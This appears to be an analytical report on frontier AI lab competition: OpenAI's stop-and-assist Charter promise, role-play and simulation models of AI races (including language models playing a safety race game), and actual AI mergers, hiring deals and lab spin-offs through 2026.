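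A shared measure of capability would make false claims harder. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. These measures could show which lab has the stronger model, but estimating whether that model's successor will be AGI within two years would still take judgement.

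### What investors would lose

Investors in the follower would bear much of the cost if it stopped competing. Not For Private Gain notes that the nonprofit's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in the October 2025 restructuring, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. Much of that value depends on OpenAI continuing to compete. Investors who believed a lab's promise to stop competing would pay less for its shares, so the lab would find it harder to raise money for chips. Investors in the leader would gain, and someone with large stakes in both labs might support the arrangement.

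The nonprofit has a financial stake too, since it will receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards speed when the public might need caution. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI had presented alongside the clause as a safeguard against bad incentives.

Microsoft's experience suggests that investors may accept an AGI condition while AGI seems remote and resist it later. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 about losing access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI. Years later, that condition was central to a dispute between the companies.

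### Who could enforce it

California's attorney general has the clearest route to enforcing the promise, since the San Francisco Superior Court handles disputes under the memorandum. A rival could not use the memorandum to demand help, because its terms apply only to OpenAI and the state. Even the attorney general might struggle, because the memorandum clearly requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, but it is less clear whether OpenAI must carry out every promise in it. OpenAI also doesn't have to warn the state before changing the Charter, though it must do so before changing its legal mission. And a court would find it hard to order assistance that OpenAI has left to future negotiations.

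The memorandum also requires the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. If the decision to stop racing counts as a safety issue, the directors could not refuse to stop on the grounds that investors would lose money. But they could still argue that OpenAI serves the mission best by winning. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but it cannot use this power to make the company help a rival.

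Private lawsuits look less promising. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over what he saw as broken founding promises. His lawyer told the jury that OpenAI had failed to prioritise safety as its founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury sided with Altman, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. The lawsuit alleged a breach of charitable trust, so the verdict does not settle what the stop-and-assist clause requires.

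### Pauses at other labs and proposals for a binding promise

Labs have since shown that they will accept some competitive disadvantage for safety. Republic World reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. These decisions are much easier to reverse than ceasing to compete, because a lab that pauses keeps its staff, chips and models and can resume if its rivals don't follow.

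OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed either a project set up by major governments that existing efforts would join, or a collective limit on how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. Unlike the Charter, neither would require one lab to yield to another, but both need many more parties to agree.

Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would legally bind OpenAI only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, the document that sets out its legal purpose and powers. If OpenAI made the promise part of the mission stated there, the company could not remove it without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing. This would protect the promise better than publishing it on a web page. However, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board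 at the time of the restructuring, so mostly the same people would request and approve the change.

A binding promise would also need an outside judge and a list of what the follower must hand over. It would be easier to keep if it were mutual and the leader paid for the help. In the example, any payment above about 0.14 would persuade the follower, and a payment of 0.2 leaves both labs better off than if they had kept racing. As in a purchase, the leader would pay the follower, but the labs could agree on the amount before either knew which of them would pay.

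## How games and simulations represent the absorption of a rival

The models so far assume that labs respond predictably to incentives. Games and simulations can test this assumption by letting people or AI models make the decisions. They could also show how players act when one can absorb another, but few designs allow this. In role-playing games, players can negotiate a takeover. One near-future scenario includes a government plan to give the leading lab its rivals' chips. The computerised races keep the number of players fixed.

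Five features describe how a game handles absorption: what triggers it, who absorbs whom, what transfers, what the absorbed player can still win, and whether players know the rule beforehand. A rule can change behaviour before a takeover only if players know about it. As in the earlier buyout contest, what the absorbed player can still win determines how hard players try not to fall behind.

### Role-playing exercises

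Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition to develop AI. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe its early versions, which they had tried at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. Players act as presidents, defence ministers, company executives and similar figures, and pursue the goals those people would have. A game has four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In every turn, the players negotiate, choose public and private actions, and then hear from a facilitator how the world has changed.

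For the first two years of the project, the game had almost no fixed rules. Players could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided whether it worked, sometimes using a random number generator. Some players acquired other organisations to get their information and intellectual property. Others lured away researchers, spied on competitors or broke up technology companies. A takeover could therefore happen whenever the players agreed to one and the facilitator accepted it, but the terms differed from game to game. The paper does not report how many acquisitions took place or whether they slowed anyone down.

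A later version has eight roles. Two players lead the American government, two lead the Chinese government, and the other four run Alphabet, which owns Google, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. Each organisation has a limited amount of AI talent, which its players divide between research and new products. They roll one die for each unit of talent they put into a project, and the result determines whether the project succeeds. Players' actions can also move talent from one organisation to another.

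A buyer that acquired a rival's talent would presumably roll more dice, but this need not change how soon a technology arrives. Suppose, as an invented rule, that a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. If two labs roll three dice each, each lab has a 42% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. A merged lab rolling all six dice also has a 67% chance. The merger changes who gets the technology, but it delays the technology only if the merged lab uses some of its talent for something else, such as safety.

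This version also has only one company in each country, so it cannot show what happens when two American labs merge. It is better suited to exploring whether a government would take over its national company. Avin and colleagues found that alliances could be stable between a government and a company in the same country, between governments, and between companies. Later versions of Intelligence Rising include more developers, among them Microsoft and Baidu, which makes more mergers possible.

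In almost every game with the eight roles, players kept putting everything they could spend on research into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and even after earlier advances had turned out to be risky or destabilising. If the leaders of a merged lab behaved this way, losing a rival would not slow them down. The game may exaggerate this tendency, though, because it gives players a tree of technologies to unlock and fits dramatic technological change into the 4 to 16 years that a game covers.

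Players did sometimes hold back together, and they did not need a takeover to do so. Avin and colleagues report that cooperation on safety helped everyone and was often necessary for a good outcome. It was easier to arrange if it began early, or if the players faced a common threat such as a major accident or an unsafe technology close to completion.

Some evidence suggests that acting out a conflict helps people predict it. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast the decisions made in real conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. Groups that played the roles and interacted with one another were much more accurate.

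That research dealt with particular conflicts whose outcomes the researchers could check, but no one can yet check a forecast about a merger between labs close to AGI. The results of a role-play also depend on who is playing, and Avin and colleagues found that many participants had little idea what a technology executive or the head of an AI lab would do. A role-play could still reveal an obstacle that a formal model leaves out, such as a research director who refuses to work for the buyer. The share of games that ended in a merger would be much less useful for estimating how likely one is.

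### A scenario in which the government moves the chips

*AI 2027* is a detailed fictional account of how AI might develop. An American company called OpenBrain leads the race, ahead of several other American companies and China's main developer, DeepCent. By August 2027, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research. The White House worries about losing to China and makes contingency plans. If the American lead comes under threat, it could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to take the trailing American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain.

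The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. A threat from abroad triggers it, regardless of whether OpenBrain is careful or one of its American rivals is close to AGI. The plan transfers only computing power and does not mention the trailing companies' researchers or models, or any payment.

The transfer is meant to speed up OpenBrain's research. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Yet algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as before, because OpenBrain does not have enough chips to run the experiments. If Gan's assumption about the returns to research chips also held here, giving OpenBrain 2.5 times as many would make its research roughly 1.6 times as fast. OpenBrain could use the extra time to test its systems more thoroughly,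 but the plan does not require it to.

The transfer would also do little to relieve race pressure. In July 2027, the trailing American companies release systems that are only approaching the level OpenBrain reached in January, so they are about six months behind, while DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain hurries mainly because of DeepCent, and taking chips from American companies would leave DeepCent in the race.

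By this point, China has put almost all of its computing power to work for DeepCent. DeepCent therefore has hardly any domestic competition, yet it does not slow down. It advances at half OpenBrain's pace mainly because it has fewer chips. DeepCent's continued effort is consistent with the models in which the nearest rival matters most, but a story cannot confirm them, since its authors decided how everyone in it would behave.

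The scenario does not describe how the trailing companies would respond if they learned of the plan. They have already asked for regulation to slow OpenBrain and failed to get it. If they expected to lose their data centres without compensation, they might move chips abroad or look for a buyer before that happened. The government could keep the plan secret to avoid this, but a secret plan would not reduce race pressure before it was carried out.

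*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario by AI Futures Project, changes the size of OpenBrain's lead. At the start of 2027, two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each only one month behind it. The group chose this setup because several companies were competing for the lead in early 2026, and it saw no reason for this to stop.

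In these conditions, an order to give OpenBrain its rivals' chips would instead remove the two competitors that put the most pressure on OpenBrain, much as lab A does by absorbing lab B in the earlier three-lab example. The order would also be harder to justify. With a gap of one month, the government might pick a company that was about to fall behind, and NeuroMorph or Elaris Labs could try to overtake OpenBrain before the order took effect.

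### Evolutionary races

Other researchers simulate races on a computer, with simple strategies in place of people. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two teams must complete a certain number of steps to reach a prize. In each round, a team can develop safely, at a cost, or unsafely, which costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast in the main examples. A team that has developed unsafely may suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned, and the risk rises with the number of times it did so.

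The simulation has 100 players who repeatedly meet in pairs. Some always develop safely and some never do. Others start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. Players tend to imitate those who earn more, so a successful strategy spreads. A strategy can spread to all 100 players, but this is different from one lab acquiring another, because the players still have separate interests and any two who meet still compete for the prize.

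The outcome depends on how close and how valuable the prize is. If it is close and far larger than what teams earn along the way, two simple comparisons explain most of the results. Let s be the speed of unsafe development and p the chance of a setback for a team that is always unsafe. Two safe teams each expect half the prize. Two unsafe teams also expect half each and reach it s times as fast, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both teams are therefore better off being safe if:

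p > 1 − 1/s

When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, this means a risk above 33%. A higher risk is necessary before safe strategies spread, because an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet either kind of opponent. A safe team then wins an average of a quarter of the prize, and an unsafe team wins three quarters, before counting its greater speed and the risk of a setback. Safe development spreads only if:

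p > 1 − 1/(3s)

Safe development prevails when the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, every team would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe development takes over anyway. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful there. Below 33%, they find that requiring safety would make the teams worse off. That finding is based only on the teams' own payoffs, so it leaves out harm to the public.

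The model has no payment for the loser, but it is easy to add one. Suppose an unsafe team that beats a safe team, and avoids a setback, gives it a share φ of the prize, as it might if it bought the loser. Safe development then spreads if p > 1 − 1/[s(3 − 4φ)]. (This extension is not in the paper.)

| Share of the prize that goes to the beaten team | Risk above which safe development spreads |
|---|---|
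| 0% | 78% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 50% | 33% |

The dilemma zone shrinks as the beaten team's share of the prize rises, and it disappears when that share reaches half. Even a quarter of the prize removes only about a quarter of the zone.

If the prize is far away, what the teams earn in each round matters more than the prize. With a 60% risk, safe strategies then win without any help, so there is little race pressure for a merger to remove. Han and colleagues report that their results also hold for races among more than two teams and for setbacks that hurt the other participants. In all of these races, the number of teams stays the same from start to finish.

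### People in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* turned a version of this model into a game for pairs of people. A race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it ends with a 20% chance, so the average length is nine rounds and nobody knows which will be the last. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Each choice also earns a small amount straight away:

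| | Opponent is safe | Opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players split it. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of this setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser faces no setback and keeps its earnings from each round. Players cannot buy each other or join forces.

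Changing the maximum risk had less effect than the researchers expected. In a comparison they had planned in advance, they found no significant difference in how often people made unsafe choices between games with maximum risks of 60% and 90%. People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, also did not predict their choices in the race.

The opponent's last move was a better guide to players' choices, as the earlier section on leads described. Adding absorption to the experiment could help show why people choose unsafely. If they are mostly responding to a rival's unsafe choices, they may become more careful once the rival is absorbed, but if they want the faster progress or the extra payment in each round, they may carry on as before.

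### Language models in races of two to five

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game. In the first five rounds of two-player races, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was unsafe least often, at 17% of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite most often, at 83%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were unsafe 22% and 33% of the time. People were unsafe 56% of the time, and their play varied more than any single model's.

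The study also ran races with three, four and five players, in which copies of the same model competed against each other. Larger races need a new rule for what players earn in each round. Pham and colleagues divide a benefit of 4 among the players in proportion to their speed, and safe players also pay a cost of 1. With two players, this gives exactly the payments in the table above. The next table shows what the rule implies for larger races, along with how often two OpenAI models made unsafe choices:

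| Players | Each earns if all are safe | One unsafe player earns if the others are safe | Each earns if all are unsafe | GPT-5-nano unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 1.33 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of players rose. GPT-5-nano was most often unsafe with four players, and GPT-5.4-nano hardly changed. Each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

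Each race in the table keeps all its players until the end, so no one experiences the loss of a rival, and reading the table from bottom to top does not show a series of mergers. The payments also change with group size. When everyone is safe, each player loses 0.20 a round in a group of five and earns 0.33 in a group of three. Pham and colleagues note that the instructions also get longer with more players, and that the larger races have no matching two-player race for comparison. They therefore do not claim to have measured the effect of group size.

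A player's position made some difference. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% of the time when it was alone in last place. This fits the idea that players who fall behind take more risks. But when the instructions described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, leaders were instead unsafe more often than players in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe choices had put those players in the lead.

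The wording of the instructions often mattered more than the state of the race. Changing the executive from the most cautious type to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher who added a takeover rule to this game would have to check that any change in behaviour came from the rule and not from a word such as "merger" or "rescue".

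It is also unclear how well the models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Larger models may do better than this small one. Still, an absorption rule affects choices through what players expect to happen several rounds later, and Qwen usually got that kind of calculation wrong.

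### The designs compared

| Design | Trigger | Who absorbs whom | What transfers | What the absorbed player can still win | Known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, as Avin and colleagues describe it | A player's proposal or order | Whoever can arrange it | Open to negotiation, for example talent or intellectual property | The goals of the player's role | Players know they can try, but not on what terms |
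| *AI 2027* | A threat to the American lead | OpenBrain, with the trailing American companies' data centres | Computing power | Not specified | A government contingency plan |
| Han and colleagues | None, number of players fixed | – | – | – | – |
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | None, always two players | – | – | – | – |
| Pham and colleagues | None, two to five players throughout | – | – | – | – |

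The only designs that allow absorption therefore lack exact rules and leave its terms open. Adding an absorption rule to one of the exact games shows what researchers could look for in an experiment.

### An absorption rule for the two-player race

This illustration uses the game that Pham and colleagues describe, with a maximum setback risk of 60%. The absorption rule is invented, and none of the results come from their paper. After a round that both labs know in advance, the lab that is ahead absorbs the other. If they are level, a coin toss decides. The merged lab has no rival, so it plays safe for the rest of the race and collects the 100 at the end unless it suffers a setback. The calculation ignores the small payments in each round, which make unsafe play slightly more attractive than it appears here.

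Without the rule, both labs playing unsafe in every round is a stable outcome, because a lab that played safe even once would fall behind and win nothing. When both always play unsafe, the winner's risk of a setback is the full 60%, so each lab's expected payoff is 20. It would be 50 if both always played safe.

Now add the rule, and suppose the absorbed lab gets nothing. Both labs still play unsafe until the merger, for the same reason as before, but the merged lab stops afterwards. Each unsafe round adds about 7.9 percentage points to its risk on average. (The risk is 60% divided by the number of rounds in the race, and one divided by the number of rounds averages 0.132.)

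| When the rule applies | Unsafe rounds | Risk of a setback | Each lab expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | All | 60% | 20 |
| After round 5 | 5 | 40% | 30 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 24% | 38 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 8% | 46 |

An early rule makes the race safer by ending the competition sooner, not by making the labs more careful while they compete. A rule for round 10 would usually come too late to apply, because only a third of races last that long.

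A payment to the absorbed lab can change how the labs behave before the merger. Suppose the rule applies after round 1 and the absorbed lab receives a share of the prize, provided that the merged lab avoids a setback. Each lab has one choice to make before the merger:

| Absorbed lab's share | If the rival is safe: safe play earns | If the rival is safe: unsafe play earns | If the rival is unsafe: safe play earns | If the rival is unsafe: unsafe play earns |
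|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 92 | 0 | 46 |
| 25% | 50 | 69 | 23 | 46 |
| 40% | 50 | 55 | 37 | 46 |
| 48% | 50 | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| 50% | 50 | 46 | 46 | 46 |

With a share of 40% or less, a lab does better by playing unsafe whatever its rival does. Mutual safe play becomes stable at about 46%, whether the rule applies after round 3 or round 5. At 48%, a lab does better by matching its rival, so both labs could settle on safe play or on unsafe play. At 50%, safe play is never worse than unsafe play.

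In the earlier buyout contest, every increase in the payment slowed both labs a little. Here, a payment below 46% changes nothing, because even a small lead decides which lab absorbs the other. The threshold varies with how dangerous unsafe play is, from 49% when the maximum risk is 10% to 43% when it is 90%.

These results assume that both labs know the rule before round 1. If they learned of it only when it took effect, a generous share could not influence their earlier choices. Both would play unsafe in round 1, as they would without a rule, and the only benefit would be the merged lab's caution afterwards.

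If the rule takes effect at a set level of capability instead of after a fixed round, it protects careful labs later and less reliably than reckless ones. Suppose it applies when a lab has advanced 6 steps. Two unsafe labs reach that point after four rounds, with a risk of 32% for the merged lab. Two safe labs need six rounds, and a fifth of races end before then.

A merged lab might still play unsafe. One more unsafe round reduces its expected winnings by about 8 if the maximum risk is 60%, but by only about 1.3 if the maximum is 10%. If the lab still earned 1.4 more per round by being unsafe, as it did when it had a rival, it would have little reason to stop in the 10% case. And if a third lab stayed in the race, both remaining labs could keep playing unsafe until the end, leaving the winner with the same 60% risk as without the merger.

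Researchers could test these predictions by randomly assigning pairs of people to different versions of the rule and comparing their choices in round 1, before anyone is ahead. If people behave as calculated, raising the absorbed player's share from 40% to 50% should make them much more careful, while raising it from 0% to 25% should have no effect. Their behaviour would probably change more gradually. In the original experiment, people made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, although an evolutionary model of the same game predicts a fall from 98% to 2% over that range.

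## What actual AI mergers, takeovers and hiring deals have done

No known AI deal completed by early December 2026 joined two independent frontier labs. The closest cases are two failed attempts, a merger of two labs that already had the same owner, and several deals with companies that were not at the frontier. These cases still show where researchers and chips go when a company gives up its independence, and the models' results depend heavily on where they go.

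### Google Brain and DeepMind

In April 2023, Google merged its two AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Google had started Brain and had owned DeepMind since 2014, so the number of independently controlled labs stayed the same. The merger moved researchers and chips from separate projects to one series of models, Gemini, which Google first released that December.

Google merged the groups to move faster. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the combined team would accelerate the company's progress in AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and Google was trying to catch up. In the earlier three-lab example, a merger that brings a follower closer to the leader makes the race more dangerous, and this merger may have had that effect. But Google might have sped up just as much by giving one of the two groups priority.

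### Two attempts to join frontier labs

OpenAI's board came closer to reducing the number of frontier labs in November 2023, when it proposed a merger to Anthropic after firing Altman. The board reportedly wanted Amodei to run the merged company, and he declined.

Even if he had accepted, OpenAI's staff might not have stayed. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board brought Altman back. If they had gone, Anthropic would have merged with a company that had lost most of its researchers. Microsoft, which already had plenty of chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, would have gained a frontier lab of its own, and the number of leading labs would have stayed at three.

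Elon Musk, who by then had his own lab, xAI, made the second attempt. In February 2025, he led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. xAI backed the offer, so the two labs could have come under the same owner. OpenAI's board rejected the offer within days. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and a takeover by him could have caused a walkout like the one in 2023.

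### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

xAI itself lost its independence in February 2026, when it merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. On 6 May, according to DIGITIMES, Musk declared xAI dissolved. The number of frontier labs did not fall, because SpaceX had no lab of its own and kept developing xAI's Grok models under the name SpaceXAI. The merger mainly gave the lab a richer owner. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* puts SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 at $20.7 billion, twice the previous figure, with AI taking the largest share.

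SpaceX then bought Cursor, a coding assistant that relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2026, SpaceX announced that it could either buy the company or pay it $10 billion to work together, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). The Decoder describes the purchase as a trade of chips for talent. xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff, and Musk was replacing them with people from Tesla and from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business.

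SpaceX's purchase of Cursor seems to have sped up development before it closed. When SpaceX announced the purchase in June, Cursor's employees had spent weeks in xAI's offices working on a joint model. That model, Grok 4.5, came out in July, and the purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX was trying to catch up with two stronger labs, so this is another case of a follower gaining capability.

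### Chips that SpaceX rents to its rivals

SpaceX has also rented computing power to its competitors without merging with them. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Willison (2026) adds in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Anthropic booked part of the larger Colossus 2 and that Google rented capacity too.

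IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for AI compute once SpaceX delivers everything Anthropic ordered, and puts Google's contractual fee at $920 million a month. At those rates, it would take about 15 months for the two companies' combined payments to match the price of Cursor. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the rent already provides more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

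SpaceX had spare chips, since xAI reportedly used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays and mismatched chips. Anthropic uses the site to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. This can still speed up Anthropic's research by freeing other chips for training.

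The effect on SpaceX's own development is less clear. In August 2026, Musk temporarily renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", but he also told staff the company had to succeed in software. SpaceX ended its AI companions project in September and broke up the 60-person team behind its image and video generator in November. It moved engineers from another project, Digital Optimus, to work on Grok's core capabilities, so some of these cuts may have helped Grok.

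A lab that rents chips to its rivals has a financial interest in their success, which lowers its enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, much as a payment to the loser does. But the arrangement gives SpaceX power over a competitor. Musk says SpaceX can take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, and Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm.

### Hiring deals

Between March and August 2024, Microsoft made a hiring deal with the start-up Inflection, Amazon with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Alexandros Kazimirov, writing in ProMarket, describes a common pattern in which the buyer took a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology and hired most or all of its employees. The licence fee paid off the start-up's investors and left some money for what remained of the company.

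Character.AI, Inflection and Adept had all been developing large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. After the deals, Character.AI and Inflection worked on user interfaces for such models, and Adept worked on software agents. Within months, the buyers had put their new engineers in charge of internal AI units and released models of their own. Three small developers therefore left the race to build models, while much richer companies strengthened their position in it. None of the three was a leading lab, although Inflection had planned to train models far larger than OpenAI's GPT-4.

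Google hired fewer people in its 2025 deal with Windsurf, a coding start-up. According to the National Law Review's *How AI talent deals are testing Clayton Act Section 7*, Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers for DeepMind. It took no ownership stake.

A hiring deal can also disrupt the buyer's competitors. Meta made one in 2025 with Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google, Scale's largest client, then stopped using Scale because they feared that Meta would learn their secrets. Losing a supplier might slow a rival for a while, but it doesn't make the rival more careful.

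Newer deals and talks resemble the earlier ones, and none would combine two frontier labs. Google wants another start-up's technology and staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). bdnews24's *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) reports early talks with a developer that had just released its first open model. Nvidia might buy Reflection outright or make a hiring deal, which could avoid a long regulatory review. SpaceX is discussing a merger with Musk's carmaker Tesla, according to bdnews24's *SpaceX, Tesla merger talks progress, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have come close to an agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

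An undated forum post, *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, predicted that the cost of computing power would soon reduce about a dozen major developers to two or three. One reply pointed out that training gets cheaper over time, so latecomers can build competitive models for much less. Another suggested that companies would either finance the largest data centres alone or temporarily stop expanding. Renting has since become another option, as Anthropic could get a rival's chips and stay independent.

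### The cases compared

| Deal | Independent frontier labs | Staff | Computing power | Development afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain and DeepMind, 2023 | No change | Into one group | Stayed with Google | First Gemini model within eight months |
| OpenAI board's approach to Anthropic, 2023 | No change | Most of OpenAI's threatened to leave | No transfer | Both labs continued |
| Musk's bid for OpenAI, 2025 | No change | No transfer | No transfer | Both labs continued |
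| SpaceX and xAI, 2026 | No change | To SpaceX, after many departures | To SpaceX, which rents much of it to rivals | Grok continued, some other projects ended |
| SpaceX and Cursor, 2026 | No change | To SpaceX | SpaceX's chips became available to Cursor's team | Joint model before the deal closed |
| Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, 2024 | No change, but three fewer start-ups building language models | Most or all to the buyers | Unclear | Buyers released their own models |
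| Windsurf, 2025 | No change | Leaders and some researchers to Google | Unclear | Unclear |

The table can't show whether deals speed up AI development, because it has no comparison group. Google released Gemini soon after merging its labs, but ChatGPT's success was pushing the whole industry to move faster at the time. Measuring the merger's effect would require comparing Google with a similar company that faced the same pressure but kept its labs separate.

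The hiring deals may not be what caused start-ups to stop training large models. The start-ups may have agreed to the deals because they could no longer afford the training, in which case they would have stopped anyway. Kazimirov leaves open whether these three start-ups were adjusting to a changing market or whether the buyers pushed them out. Cunningham and colleagues could compare thousands of drug projects, but there have been only a handful of AI deals, and hardly any two had the same terms.

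The cases provide even less evidence about safety. Labs seldom publish what they spend on it, so a merger could change that spending without outsiders noticing. No deal has removed a frontier lab, so none tests the main prediction of the race models, which is about how the remaining labs would behave.

### New labs founded by people who left

People who left OpenAI have founded more AI developers than any merger has removed from the frontier. Anthropic's founders left first. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, took part in the attempt to remove Altman, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left that September and started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025.

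Investors have made this easier. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion within five months of its founding, and Exame's *Nvidia estuda aporte de US$ 2,5 bilhões na Thinking Machines* (2026) reports that it grew from about 30 employees to at least 140 in a year. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* describes funding talks that would value the company at $40 billion or more. Safe Superintelligence has no product, but a deal with Nvidia in July 2026 should increase its computing power tenfold, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

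Google has lost senior people too. Jeff Dean, who helped found Brain and became Google's chief scientist when Brain merged with DeepMind, has raised $1.2 billion for a company called Discovery Loop. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* cites a Financial Times report that he founded it with other former senior Google employees and has hired 43 people. Dean left more than three years after the merger, so it may have had nothing to do with his decision.

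Departures like these can undo a merger because a buyer owns a lab's chips and models but not its researchers. In California, where most American frontier labs are based, employers generally can't stop staff from joining or founding a competitor. A buyer can pay people to stay, and Shivam reports that Nvidia's $12.93 billion offer for Hugging Face includes up to $1 billion for this, about 8% of the price. But such payments end after a few years and are less likely to keep researchers who think the merged lab is dangerous.

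New labs take time to catch up, however. Thinking Machines released its first in-house model 17 months after it was founded, and Safe Superintelligence had shown nothing in public after two years. A merger could therefore increase the leading lab's advantage for a year or two even if many researchers left. That would be valuable if AGI were about to arrive, but much less so if it were ten years away.

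### Whether removing xAI would help

In spring 2026, contributors to an online AI safety forum debated whether the world would be safer if one lab took over another. Several arguments concerned xAI. One contributor thought that xAI and Chinese developers drove OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to race, and that xAI was much harder to make deals with than those three.

A reluctant lab can matter a great deal if an agreement needs everyone's consent. Suppose that three labs each have an 80% chance of accepting a safety agreement, that xAI has a 30% chance, and that they decide independently. All four then accept only 15% of the time. Without xAI, the other three all accept 51% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

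Others replied that xAI was no longer a frontier lab and had not produced a leading model for some time. All 11 of Musk's co-founders had left. If so, a takeover might speed up the race by giving xAI's chips to a developer that could make better use of them. Under Gan's assumption about research chips, a lab with 50% more of them would advance about 1.2 times as fast. The increase in chips in use would be even larger, since xAI had left much of its capacity idle.

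How far behind xAI was therefore matters, and the contributors disagreed about this too, with estimates of three and seven months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, removing a distant follower does not increase the leader's lead. If xAI was close, removing it would relieve more pressure, but its staff and chips would also be worth more to the buyer.

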